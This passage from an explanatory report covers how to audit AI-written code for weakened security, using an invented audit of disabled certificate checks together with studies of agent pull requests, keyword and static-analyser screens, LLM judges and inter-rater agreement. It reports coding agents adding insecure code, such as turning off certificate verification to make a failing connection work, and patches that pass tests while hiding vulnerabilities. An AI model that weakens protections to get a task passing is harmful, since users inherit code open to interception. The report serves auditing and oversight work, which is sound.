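An audit that collected its corpus this way would therefore measure a mixture of AI-written and human-written code. If one in three commits in the corpus is AI-written, the measured rate is one third of the AI rate plus two thirds of the human rate, and the auditor knows neither of those two rates. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using such scores to decide which commits to look at first, and using recorded credit to establish who wrote them.

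### The main corpora

Three collections recur in this field, and they differ in unit, period and rule of entry.

| Corpus | Size | Period | What gets a change in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIDev*, full | 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories | December 2024 to July 2025 | One of five agents was identified as the author of the pull request |
| *AIDev*, popular subset | 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories | Same | As above, in a project with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) |
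| *SWE-chat*, second release | Almost 18,000 sessions in 707 repositories | To September 2026 | The developer installed the logging tool and published the logs |
| Files crediting an AI tool | 7,703 files | Search in February 2024 | The file contains a phrase such as "by ChatGPT" |

A large collection of AI-written code is not necessarily representative. *AIDev* identifies agents through pull requests and the census mostly through commits, and Khosravani and Mockus found that the two contain nearly opposite mixes of agents. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in *AIDev* but only 843 commits in the census, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The researchers attribute this to how people use the tools. Codex runs in the cloud and submits pull requests, which projects squash, while Claude Code commits directly from the developer's machine. Over the period that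 *AIDev* covers, a search of pull requests alone misses 79% of the projects in which the census found Claude Code commits.

*SWE-chat* is skewed in a different way. About 69% of its sessions are with Claude Code, and about 16% come from a single repository owned by Entire.io, which makes the logging tool.

### How selection moves the rate

The mix of agents in a corpus can change a result even if every measurement is correct. Siddiq and colleagues classed 3.85% of the pull requests in *AIDev*'s popular subset as security-related, but only 1.3% of those from Codex. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in that subset and 87% of those in the full collection. If each agent's rate were the same in both (treating the three agents other than Codex and Claude Code as one group), about 2.2% of the full collection would be classed as security-related. Restricting the corpus to popular projects would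 then have raised the rate by three quarters solely by changing the mix of agents.

Where auditors look also affects what kind of work they see. Devin both opens pull requests and commits directly, so Khosravani and Mockus could compare the two. New features made up 45% of its pull requests of known type but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of the commits. The pull requests and commits came from different projects, which may explain part of the gap. The difference could still matter a good deal for the invented audit, because an agent fixing a failed connection probably has more reason to turn off certificate checks than one adding a page to a website.

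Commits also omit code that developers or agents discarded. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced was committed. Most of the rest was code the person decided not to keep. Commits also omit mistakes that agents fix before committing. Leith tracked the development of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude and found that 14.3% of the steps in which it generated code contained an error that its own tests later caught. None of these errors appear in the commit history. Leith studied one project with one user, and the errors were mostly ordinary bugs as far as the tests could show, so the percentage is weak evidence about security in other projects.

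The effect on a rate follows from a short formula:

rate among committed edits = rate among generated edits × (share of cases that survive ÷ share of all edits that survive)

Suppose 59.4% of all edits survive to be committed. If reviewers spot most disabled certificate checks and only 20% of those survive, their rate in committed code is about a third of their rate in generated code. Disabled checks could also survive more often than other edits, because tests look for code that doesn't work, and turning off the check makes a failing connection work. If 90% survive, the committed rate is about one and a half times the generated rate. Without session logs, an auditor can't tell which is closer to the truth. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know what reaches users, because they need the committed rate, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the model tends to write.

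Missing credit is a harder problem, because uncredited edits do reach users. Suppose the invented corpus holds only credited edits, with 6 cases per million, and there are equally many uncredited edits, with 18 cases per million. The rate over all of them would be 12 per million, twice what the audit found. Nobody knows whether uncredited edits are worse. A developer might delete the trailer to hide careless work or because an employer wants tidy commit messages, and we can't infer much about certificate checks from either reason.

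All of these corpora are public, so private code raises the same problem on a larger scale. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents might do worse inside companies, because old code there often lacks documentation, or that they might do better where internal libraries are well organised.

Counts of known vulnerabilities have the same gaps. Researchers at Georgia Tech count the CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) that they can trace to AI-written code. The researcher behind the count calls it a lower bound, which is reasonable because a flaw is counted only if somebody finds it, reports it, and can still tell that an AI system wrote the code. But mistaken attribution can inflate the count, since a commit with a trailer crediting an AI system may contain a person's mistake. Calculating a rate would also require the total amount of AI-written code, which is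 just as hard to establish.

The count also can't be used to rank tools. Segal and colleagues examined the fixes for vulnerabilities rather than their causes, and found that Claude was credited in 306 of the 448 advisories that directly credited an agent. They warn against reading this as market share, because some tools sign their work more consistently than others.

### The population a result describes

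An audit's rate applies to the edits that could have entered its corpus. If the million edits in the invented example came from pull requests that agents opened under their own accounts in public projects between March and May 2026, the rate is 6 confirmed cases per million edits of that kind. Applying it to all AI-written code would require evidence that private projects, uncredited edits and direct commits have similar rates.

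Comparisons with human code need the same care, because uncredited AI work ends up in the human group. Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 5.0% of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests in *AIDev* contained explicit signs of an agent. If agents turn off certificate checks more often than people do, this mixing makes the difference look smaller than it is.

Results also become outdated as tools change. Schreiber and Tippe's files date from before February 2024, when most of the credited code came from ChatGPT and a person had to paste it in. The pull requests in *AIDev* stop in the summer of 2025, which Leith notes was before a marked improvement in models' coding ability that November. A rate from either corpus describes tools that many developers have since replaced, and a newer model could do better or worse on any particular pattern.

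Even a single corpus can change within months. Between the April and September 2026 releases of *SWE-chat*, the share of agents' code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The rise may reflect better models, but it may also reflect changes in the corpus, since the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. To tell whether a new model is safer, an auditor has to hold the projects and the kind of work fixed, or at least compare the same agent in the same projects before and after the model changes.

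Pooling data over a long period hides such shifts. In the projects that Horikawa and colleagues used for monthly tests, Claude Code's share of commits grew from 0.3% in mid-2025 to 10.8% in August 2026. A rate calculated over the whole period would mostly reflect its last months. Reporting cases by month and model version would avoid this, but six cases spread over a year leave most months with none.

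## Keyword screening and what it misses

Once auditors have a corpus, they need a screen, and the simplest one is a list of keywords.

### Building a keyword screen

Auditors derive the first search terms from the written definition of a case by listing what a programmer would have to type to produce the pattern. For the invented audit, the first term is `verify=False`. A Python programmer can also turn off certificate checks by setting `verify_mode` to `CERT_NONE` in the standard `ssl` module. Other languages need their own terms, such as `rejectUnauthorized` for JavaScript in Node.js.

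Next, the auditors choose which text to search. Titles, descriptions and commit messages contain only what the author chose to say about a change, while the diff contains the change itself. If the auditors search the diff, they also have to choose between added and removed lines. Some protections depend on a single line. For example, the `ssl` module can set up connections that don't check certificates unless a line such as `context.verify_mode = ssl.CERT_REQUIRED` turns the checks on. Deleting that line turns them off, but `CERT_REQUIRED` appears only in the removed text, so a search of added lines would miss the edit.

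The auditors then try the list on known cases, such as edits from older commits or public advisories that meet the definition. If the list flags 15 out of 20, the other five suggest new terms. The auditors should test the final list on a second set of known cases that they haven't used before, because a list revised to catch particular examples will do better on those than on new ones. Even the second set is probably too easy, because people often find known cases by searching for the obvious words, and a keyword list catches those cases.

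Finally, the auditors freeze the terms, the matching rules and the choice of text, then run the screen. Otherwise, someone could keep adding terms until the count looked right. If readers later discover another way of turning off the checks, the auditors can add it, run the new version on the whole corpus and report both results.

### A small screen for certificate checks

Suppose the invented audit's frozen list for Python has four terms: `verify`, `CERT_NONE`, `CERT_REQUIRED` and `check_hostname`. The screen ignores capital letters, matches parts of words, and searches the added and removed lines of the 20,000 edits to network client code. Here is how it treats four of them:

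| What the edit does | Screen | Case? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `requests.get(url, verify=False)` | Flags it | Yes |
| Adds `verify_email(address)` before a request to a newsletter service | Flags it | No, a false alarm |
| Deletes `context.verify_mode = ssl.CERT_REQUIRED`, leaving the checks off | Flags it, thanks to the removed line | Yes |
| Changes `CHECK_CERTS = True` to `CHECK_CERTS = False` | Passes over it | Yes, a missed case |

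The last edit is a case because it changes the value of `CHECK_CERTS`, which an unchanged line further down uses in `requests.get(url, verify=CHECK_CERTS)`. Adding `cert` to the keyword list would catch this edit, along with harmless ones that contain the word "certain", but would miss it if the variable were called `STRICT_MODE`. Auditors could also search a few unchanged lines around each edit, which would help if the call is close by but not if it is in another file.

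Searching for exactly `verify=False` would spare the readers most of the 2,000 flagged edits. But it would also miss code that stores the option in a dictionary, as `{"verify": False}`, and passes that dictionary to Requests.

Low precision is hard to avoid when cases are this rare. Let *p* be the share of searched edits that are cases, *R* the recall, and *f* the share of harmless edits that the screen flags by mistake. Then

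precision = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With 6 cases in 20,000 edits, *p* is 0.03%, so a screen that flags every case and only 10% of harmless edits has a precision of 0.3%. For a pattern found in 3.85% of edits, a screen with the same *R* and *f* would have a precision of 29%.

### Two keyword lists for the same pull requests

Siddiq and colleagues screened the popular subset of *AIDev* for 33 terms in six groups, such as access ("password", "token") and attacks ("injection", "exploit"). They matched whole words only.

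Overall precision was 49.8% (1,293 confirmed pull requests out of 2,598), but it varied widely between terms. Every pull request that contained "CVE", "vulnerability", "malicious" or "encryption" was security-related. For "patch", "compliance" and "token", the share was between 13% and 37%. These words have common meanings outside security. A patch can be any small change to a program, and a token is also a unit of text that a language model processes. Keeping only the first four terms would have raised precision to 100% but missed every pull request that mentions a password and none of those terms.

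Precision also depends on how common security work is in the corpus, so an auditor can't reuse a precision figure from another corpus, even for an identical list. Siddiq and colleagues ran the same terms on 4,306 pull requests that people had written in some of the same projects. The list flagged 841, and the researchers confirmed 634 as security-related, a precision of 75%. Precision was higher than for the agents' pull requests because security work made up 14.7% of the human pull requests, compared with 3.85% of the agents'. If every unconfirmed pull request is counted as harmless, the list wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless pull requests in the human group and 4.0% in the agents' group.

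Rabbi and colleagues combined word lists from three earlier studies into 66 strong terms, such as "path traversal" and "backdoor", and 11 generic ones, such as "fix" and "resolve". A strong term counted wherever it appeared, but a generic term counted only in the same sentence as a strong one or within 100 characters of it, to limit matches on ordinary bug fixes. As the rule is described, the generic terms can't change which pull requests the screen flags, because any text where one counts already contains a strong term.

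This screen flagged 1,047 pull requests. The most frequent matches included "injection" (162), "crash" (144), "race" (140) and "payload" (101), words that are also common in work unrelated to security. "Dependency injection", for instance, is a routine way of connecting the parts of a program. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then cut the 1,047 pull requests to 675.

Only 13 of Siddiq and colleagues' 33 terms are among the 66 strong ones. The longer list lacks "password", "token" and "authentication", and the shorter one lacks "bypass" and "unsafe". Neither contains "certificate", "TLS" or "verify". Neither list would flag a pull request titled "Disable TLS verification for the staging server" unless its description contained a listed term. The researchers built their lists to find security work in general, so these omissions aren't a flaw in their studies, but someone auditing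 certificate checks couldn't reuse either list.

### What descriptions leave out

Searching pull request titles and descriptions finds the changes that authors mention, and they mostly mention improvements. Nearly all the pull requests that Siddiq and colleagues confirmed added security features, fixed vulnerabilities, adjusted security settings or updated third-party libraries. An agent that turns off certificate checking to repair a connection can accurately describe its work as "Fix connection error in sync job", which contains no security term.

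Siddiq and colleagues found a milder version of this even among the pull requests they confirmed. Agents often added or extended login and permission code as part of a new feature, without presenting the change as security work. Keyword screening caught these pull requests because their text happened to include a keyword, but it would have missed similar ones that didn't.

Human developers also leave security out of their commit messages, sometimes on purpose. According to *Fixseeker* (2025), a paper on detecting unannounced security fixes, vulnerability disclosure guidelines recommend that commit messages not mention security. Attackers read public commits, so leaving security out of the message gives users more time to update.

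*Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) took known security patches from sources such as the US government's vulnerability database and checked whether their commit messages matched a list of security terms. The messages did not match for 15% of patches in Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 37% in the Linux kernel, and as many as 99% in the encryption library OpenSSL. The list's recall would therefore be about 85% in Wireshark but as low as 1% in OpenSSL. These percentages don't carry over to coding agents, because people wrote the patches years before such agents existed. The patches are also all repairs, which developers have at least some reason to mention.

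*On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (2026) examined 50,673 security commit messages from 1999 to October 2025 and found that they had grown less informative over time, which may make them less useful for screening. Messages that followed Conventional Commits, a popular format that starts each message with a label such as "fix:" or "feat:", were less informative than the others.

Text length can distort comparisons between AI agents because a longer text gives a keyword more chances to appear. Among the confirmed security pull requests, the median description had 42 words for Codex, 336 for Copilot and 421 for Claude Code. Some of the gap between Codex and Claude Code in the share of security-related pull requests may therefore reflect how much each agent writes about its work. Siddiq and colleagues did not test this, and the agents also worked on different kinds of projects.

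The screen searched pull request titles and descriptions but not linked issues, and searching those too would help somewhat. Of the 1,293 confirmed pull requests, 452 linked to an issue, and 46% of the linked issues contained security terms. Siddiq and colleagues expect that leaving out issues lost little, because pull requests that link to a security issue tend to describe the problem themselves. The confirmed pull requests can't be used to check this, because the screen had already excluded any with a keyword only in the linked issue.

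### Static analysers as screens

A static analyser analyses the code itself, so a misleading or missing description doesn't affect its results. Bandit, which handles only Python, parses a program and looks for risky calls. Semgrep, which covers many languages, and CodeQL can also trace data from a source such as user input, through variables and function calls, to a dangerous operation such as running a system command.

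Data-flow analysis can catch the edit that the keyword list missed in the example. A rule that checks only the call finds `verify=CHECK_CERTS`, which doesn't show the variable's value. An analyser that traces the variable can connect the call to `CHECK_CERTS = False` if it has a rule for certificate checks and scans both lines. But auditors often save time by scanning only the files that a change modified, and if the call is in an untouched file, the analyser misses the edit too.

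Scanning a whole file also turns up problems that predate the change, so auditors scan the code before and after each change and keep only the new findings. Rabbi and colleagues did this with Semgrep for their 675 pull requests. The new findings in Cursor's open pull requests included five certificate validation errors. An analyser can therefore detect the kind of pattern that the invented audit looks for, even in work meant to improve security.

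Of the analyser's 853 new findings, 306 concerned regular expressions that can become extremely slow on certain inputs. An auditor looking for one pattern has to switch off unrelated rules or discard their output. Deleted protections are harder to detect because most rules match dangerous code that is present. When the model in the *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* example deleted a validation function, Semgrep and CodeQL reported nothing new. An auditor can write a rule that matches the protection and flag every edit that reduces the number of matches, but must know in advance what the protection looks like.

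Analysers are most useful for pull requests whose descriptions nobody would think to search. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied 438 pull requests from *AIDev* labelled as refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They ran Bandit on the modified files before and after each commit. Of 2,528 files, 119 (4.7%) had more findings afterwards. Developers merged 27 pull requests that introduced new findings.

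Most of these findings were risky habits rather than severe vulnerabilities, and some may have been false alarms. The 4.7% also leaves out two kinds of files in which protections could have weakened. Almukhtar and colleagues counted only the net change in each file, which misses any file where a new finding replaced an old one. They also excluded newly created files, which have no earlier version to compare. For example, the 4.7% would not include a new file in which an agent wrote a network client with certificate checks turned off.

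### Combining analysers on SWE-bench patches

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used all three analysers on a much larger scale. They drew on SWE-bench, a benchmark that pairs real GitHub issues from Python projects with the pull requests that resolved them. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote a patch for each of 21,294 issues, given the issue and the files the developers had changed. The researchers also examined patches by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and four agent systems, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, on a smaller test set of 2,294 issues.

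They scanned every modified file before and after the patch, tracking renamed files so that old problems would not count as new. They kept a file only if at least two of the three analysers reported a new problem in it. One researcher then read each remaining finding and discarded those that posed no plausible threat, such as those in test files.

| Patches by | Issues | New findings | Left after the vote | Confirmed |
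|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 1,440 | 185 | 135 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 1,398 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 71 | 6 | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 1,057 | 54 | 4 |

The vote removed 87% of the findings in Llama's patches and 99% of those in the developers' patches. A simplified calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each of three analysers catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless files, independently of the others. Flagging a file when at least one analyser flags it would catch 94% of cases and wrongly flag 14% of harmless files. Requiring at least two would wrongly flag only 0.7% of harmless files, but would catch only 65% of cases. Real analysers share rules and blind spots, so their errors are not independent and the true figures would differ.

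Sajadi and colleagues compared warnings by file rather than by line because two analysers can flag the same problem on different lines. In one patch by OpenHands, Semgrep flagged the line that saved some data in an unsafe format, and Bandit flagged the line that loaded it, 31 lines further down. But two unrelated warnings in one file also count as agreement, and this is more likely in large or heavily modified files.

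After the vote, precision was 73% for Llama's patches, 23% for OpenHands's (44 of 195 findings confirmed) and 7% for SWE-agent's. At least 122 of the OpenHands findings were in test files, scripts for reproducing the bug, or auxiliary files the agent had left in the project. A vote between analysers can't remove such findings, because the code does contain what the analysers report. A filter on file names would have removed many of them before anyone read them.

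Sajadi and colleagues read 60 warnings that the vote had discarded, 20 from each analyser. Six were about insecure code that a patch had newly added, four in developers' patches and two in AI-generated ones. The researchers warn against treating this small sample as an estimate of the miss rate and describe their counts as conservative.

The discarded warnings matter for the main comparison, in which Llama introduced 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers. The vote discarded 1,255 warnings from Llama's patches and 1,381 from the developers'. If 5% of each were real, Llama's total would be about 198 and the developers' about 81, and the ratio would fall from 11 to 2.4. The raw warning totals are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's separate counts for the three analysers add up to 1,105 for the developers' patches, not 1,398.

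Voting has a further drawback when an audit targets a single rare pattern. If only one of the three analysers has a rule for the pattern, a case passes the vote only when another analyser happens to flag something else in the same file. With six cases in a million edits, it makes more sense to select every edit that any analyser flags and read the extra results.

### Language models as screens

Unlike a word list, a language model can classify text by meaning. It can distinguish a password token from a unit of text, and it needs no separate rule for each way of disabling a check. But Rabbi and colleagues gave Gemini only titles and descriptions, so it could reject irrelevant pull requests but could not detect a disabled check that the text didn't mention. A model given the diff could detect one, but it would have to process every edit in the corpus.

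Placing a model after a keyword list can only lower recall. If the list flags 80% of cases and the model keeps 80% of those, the audit retains 64%. In the study of hidden text on GitHub, the model mislabeled 11 of the 43 attacks that reviewers later confirmed. Auditors also have to freeze the model version and the instructions, since a provider's update could change which edits the screen flags even when the corpus stays the same.

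### Precision says nothing about recall

Whichever screen the auditors choose, they can learn only its precision from reading the edits it flags. Suppose a screen flags 2,000 edits in each of two corpora, and 6 of the flagged edits in each are cases. In the first corpus, these are the only cases, so recall is 100%. In the second, the unflagged edits contain another 594 cases, so recall is 1%. Readers would calculate the same precision, 0.3%, for both corpora. Hiring more readers or giving them a better rule would not reveal the difference in recall, because they never receive the unflagged edits.

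Even a broad keyword list can lack important terms. Siddiq and colleagues describe their keyword filter as a "high-recall first pass", but it lacks the relevant terms for certificate checks. To find out what a screen misses, auditors need evidence from outside its output, such as a sample of unflagged edits or known cases found by other means.

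## Deciding by hand which flagged edits count

The screen in the invented audit flagged 2,000 edits, and readers accepted six of them as cases. Before reading, the auditors need a written rule for deciding whether borderline edits count. Otherwise, two readers can reach different totals from the same edits even if neither makes a mistake.

### What the rule has to settle

The invented audit excludes test code, so its rule must define test code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysers before and after each of 302,579 commits credited to AI tools, and excluded test files by their paths and names. This method is quick and consistent, but it would fail to exclude a test helper stored in an ordinary folder.

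In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks (programs that organise language models into coding agents). They reviewed by hand 252 patches that passed functional checks but were flagged by security checks, and confirmed 170 failures. Their rule excludes patterns that appear only in test code nobody will deploy, but they counted one failure in test code because it brought a previously fixed vulnerability back into the project.

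Example programs raise a similar problem. They don't run in the finished product, but users copy them into programs that do.

An agent may also turn off certificate checks in one commit and restore them in the next. Liu and colleagues compared each commit with the version before it, so they would count one weakness introduced and one fixed. *The Quiet Contributions* compared projects before and after a whole pull request, so it would count neither. Comparing commits is better for studying what agents write, and comparing whole pull requests for studying what reaches users.

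Some risky settings are safe in context. In one commit that Liu and colleagues describe, Copilot added `shell=True`, which passes a command to the system's command interpreter. This is dangerous if the command contains text from an untrusted source, but here the command was fixed. They still treat it as a security issue because a later change could make it exploitable. Bai and colleagues reject patterns that look dangerous but are harmless in context, so they would probably exclude this edit.

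Moved code can look like new code. Liu and colleagues matched an analyser's findings before and after a commit if they had the same rule and message and were on the same or a nearby line. This handles code that shifts down a few lines, but if an agent moved an insecure function to another file, the method would record a fix in the first file and a new weakness in the second.

Auditors also have to state in the rule whether intent matters. Intent is a poor criterion for an audit of weakening, since a diff seldom shows why an agent made a change. Adding `verify=False` also creates the same risk whether the user demanded it or the agent did it unprompted. Auditors can record the reason separately when it appears in a session log.

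Finally, some edits leave a protection only partly in place. Bai and colleagues used a "partial" category for patches that contained a visible attempt at a defence but left a plausible way around it. These made up 39 of their 170 confirmed failures, so excluding them would have reduced the count to 131.

### One rule applied to four hard edits

Suppose the invented audit uses this rule. An edit is a case if it leaves non-test code accepting certificates without checking them, unless the same code already did so before the pull request. Example programs count as non-test code. An edit is not a case if another check protects equally well or if the same pull request restores the check. Moving code without changing it does not count, and the reason for the edit does not matter.

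A looser rule might count every edit outside test folders that adds a line turning off the library's own check. The two rules treat these four edits differently:

| Edit | Main rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `verify=False` to `examples/quickstart.py`, which the manual tells users to copy | Case, one of the six | Case |
| Adds `verify=False`, which a later commit in the same pull request removes | Not a case | Case |
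| Sets `CERT_NONE`, but accepts only a server whose certificate matches a stored fingerprint (a short code computed from the certificate) | Not a case | Case |
| Moves a function containing `verify=False` to another file | Not a case | Case |

If the rules agree on all other edits, the looser rule raises the count from 6 to 9, and the rate from 6 to 9 per million. Keeping the main rule but excluding example programs would lower the count to 5. The highest count is 80% above the lowest, even though the corpus and the screen are the same and no reader has made an error. A report that publishes a rate therefore needs to state the rule used, and preferably list the hard edits and their verdicts.

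Readers will still find edits that the rule doesn't cover. When a new patch led Bai and colleagues to refine their coding scheme, they went back and updated earlier judgments. An auditor who clarifies the rule after 1,500 edits should likewise reread the earlier edits that the change could affect, or the verdict on an edit will depend on when it was read.

### Introduced weaknesses and net change

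Suppose an agent removes `verify=False` from `download.py` and adds it to `upload.py`. The net change is zero, but an attacker can now intercept uploads, so the audit should record one weakness introduced and one fixed.

The 98.53% of silent pull requests with no net change in *The Quiet Contributions* may include such swaps. "Silent" means that developers merged or closed the pull request without any comments or discussion, not that an agent concealed anything. OpenAI's Codex made 4,557 of the 4,762 silent pull requests, so the result is largely about one agent's undiscussed work.

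Other figures in the study suggest that added and removed weaknesses often cancelled out. Among rejected Codex pull requests, 4.69% introduced a weakness that can let an attacker's text run as program code, and 4.69% fixed one. For another type of weakness, both shares were 9.80% among Cursor's accepted pull requests. The researchers checked these equal shares by hand and thought they were probably coincidental. Moved code could also produce them, because the analyser's old finding would disappear and an identical one would appear elsewhere. The paper gives no rule for pairing such findings. A net count doesn't need one, because the two findings cancel out.

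In the larger corpus that Liu and colleagues studied, AI-credited commits introduced far more issues than the net change would suggest. They introduced 432,748 code smells (habits that make code harder to maintain) and fixed 439,817, a net reduction of only 7,069. They also introduced 22,687 security issues, about 1.5 times as many as they fixed, so the net increase was about a third of the number introduced.

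### How far flags shrink on inspection

Human inspection can remove most of what an automatic screen flags. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) used two language models to screen 16,112 file changes from *AIDev* for risky patterns. The screen flagged 294 possible secrets, such as passwords or access keys written into the code. They report that 272 of these fitted the pattern, but only 74 were genuine, live credentials. A placeholder password in a template, for instance, fits the pattern but doesn't give access to anything.

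People had introduced 67.6% of the genuine secrets, and agents had introduced the other 24. Counting all 294 flags as secrets leaked by AI would have overstated the number about twelvefold. Avoiding this error required checking both whether each flag was a genuine secret and who had written it.

A review by the security company Trend Micro had more stages. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser searched about 19,000 public repositories for MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools and data. They examined whole projects, whether people or AI systems had written them.

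| Stage | Reported flaws |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini flags possible flaws | 17,558 |
| Gemini reviews them with a stricter prompt | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, reviews the sample | 438 |
| People confirm a flaw as exploitable | 93 |

People rejected 56.4% of the 438 reported flaws because the model had ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could use SQL injection to write to a database when the program already allowed such writes. Oliveira and Fiser acknowledge that some of these rejected flaws might be exploitable, since 17% of them were of a kind that can let an attacker run code. Accepting those flaws, about 42 in all, would have raised the total from 93 to 135.

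The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled flags. The article applies this percentage to 19,000 repositories to estimate about 770 vulnerabilities. The percentage should instead be multiplied by the number of flags, 15,000, which gives about 610. Trend Micro sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in a high number, although its article also stresses how many of the flags were wrong.

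Nobody read the 1,849 flags that Claude discarded. Oliveira and Fiser allow for this by assuming that Claude kept between 60% and 100% of the real flaws. If 5% of the discarded flags were real, there would be another 92 flaws in the sample, and Claude would have kept only half.

### Uncertain verdicts

Auditors can't decide some edits even after careful reading. For example, a diff might set `verify=settings.CHECK_CERTS`, with the value stored on a company's server where the auditors can't see it. They need a third verdict, "uncertain", for these edits, because a forced yes or no would be a guess that readers of the count couldn't identify.

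The choice can largely determine the result, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) illustrates. It examined 877 AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, the collection of real software issues. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 of them behaved differently from the developers' patches. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

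Most of the 77 were uncertain because the original issue didn't specify the behaviour that differed. In one, an agent had fixed an error in saving a chart. With the agent's fix, the chart lost its link to the drawing surface after reloading, whereas the developers' version kept it. The issue didn't specify whether the link had to be kept.

| Treatment of the 51 uncertain patches | Share judged incorrect |
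|---|---|
| Count them as incorrect | 73 of 77 (95%) |
| Count them as correct | 22 of 77 (29%) |
| Leave them out | 22 of 26 (85%) |

Leaving out the uncertain patches assumes that they contain the same share of errors as the decided ones. There is little reason to expect this, since the difficult patches are the ones that remain uncertain. The study estimates that 11.0% of all 877 patches were incorrect, which effectively counts every uncertain patch as correct. Counting them as incorrect would raise the estimate to about 31%. These patches concern ordinary behaviour rather than security, so neither percentage applies to certificate checks.

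*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluations keep uncertain judgments as a separate category. In the invented audit, two uncertain edits would turn a rate of 6 per million into a range of 6 to 8 per million. Each end of that range would still need a confidence bound.

Running the code can settle some doubtful edits. For example, an auditor can set up a server with a certificate that no authority has signed, then see whether the edited program connects. The auditor still has to interpret the test results. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which generated tests flagged as incorrect 16 of 257 patches already labeled "correct". On closer inspection, ten of the 16 patches were indeed incorrect, and the other six flags were false alarms.

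### Two readers and Cohen's kappa

Experienced readers often disagree about code. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 of the patches (62%).

In independent double reading, two people judge the same edits without seeing each other's verdicts, then discuss any disagreements. Auditors should also blind both readers to which agent wrote each edit and what any automatic judge concluded, since either could sway a verdict. For example, a reader who distrusts a particular agent may look harder for faults in its work. Removing names and credit lines helps, though an agent's writing style may still identify it.

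Studies often have a second reader check only a sample. Bai and colleagues gave a second reader 35 patches, and Liu and colleagues gave one 99 findings. Such samples are too small for a very rare pattern. A random tenth of the invented audit's 2,000 flagged edits would contain none of the six cases more than half the time. If two full readings aren't feasible, the second reader should receive every edit that the first accepted or was unsure about, mixed with rejected ones so that the selection doesn't reveal the first reader's verdict.

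Suppose two people do read all 2,000 edits:

| | Reader B: case | Reader B: not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: case | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reader A: not a case | 3 | 1,990 | 1,993 |
| Total | 5 | 1,995 | 2,000 |

They agree on 1,992 edits, or 99.6%. This sounds excellent, but two people who rejected nearly everything without reading it would also agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

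κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two readers would agree if they assigned verdicts at random, with A accepting 7 edits and B accepting 5. On average, they would both accept 7 × 5 ÷ 2,000 = 0.02 edits and both reject 1,993 × 1,995 ÷ 2,000 = 1,988.02. Chance agreement is therefore 99.4%, and kappa is (0.996 − 0.994) ÷ (1 − 0.994), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

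Kappa is low because chance agreement is already so high that there is little room to exceed it. If half the edits had been cases, the same eight disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.99. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the same effect in vets' examinations of dogs' eyes. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but in only one of those did they agree that the dog was unfit to breed, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data to balance the two categories but kept the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

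Critics therefore call kappa misleading for rare conditions. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that kappa ignores agreement due to expertise and unrealistically assumes that people always guess. In the invented audit, however, the low kappa reflects a real problem, because both readers accepted only two of the ten edits that at least one of them accepted.

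Reporting agreement separately for each verdict makes this easier to see. For each verdict, Kowalska and colleagues recommend doubling the number of edits that both reviewers gave that verdict, then dividing the result by itself plus the number of disagreements. Both reviewers called 2 edits cases and they disagreed on 8, so agreement on cases is 4 ÷ (4 + 8), or 33%. Agreement on non-cases is 99.8%.

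Suppose the readers discuss the eight disputed edits and accept four, which brings the audit's total to six. The total would have been two if they had counted only the edits both readers chose at first, and ten if they had counted every edit that either reader chose. Kappa is 0.33 in all three cases, so it doesn't help in deciding which total is right.

Even a high kappa would not make the count reliable. If both readers had accepted the same five edits and differed on one other, kappa would be 0.91, but the rate would be either 5 or 6 per million depending on the final verdict on that edit. Two readers who share a misunderstanding can also agree perfectly and be wrong. With so few cases, auditors can publish every accepted and disputed edit with the reasons for its verdict, so that others can check the count directly.

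### Language models as judges

Language models can apply a decision rule to far more edits than people can. Reading the 2,000 flagged edits twice, at two minutes per reading, takes 133 person-hours. In the Trend Micro review, Claude reduced the flaws that people had to inspect from 2,287 to 438.

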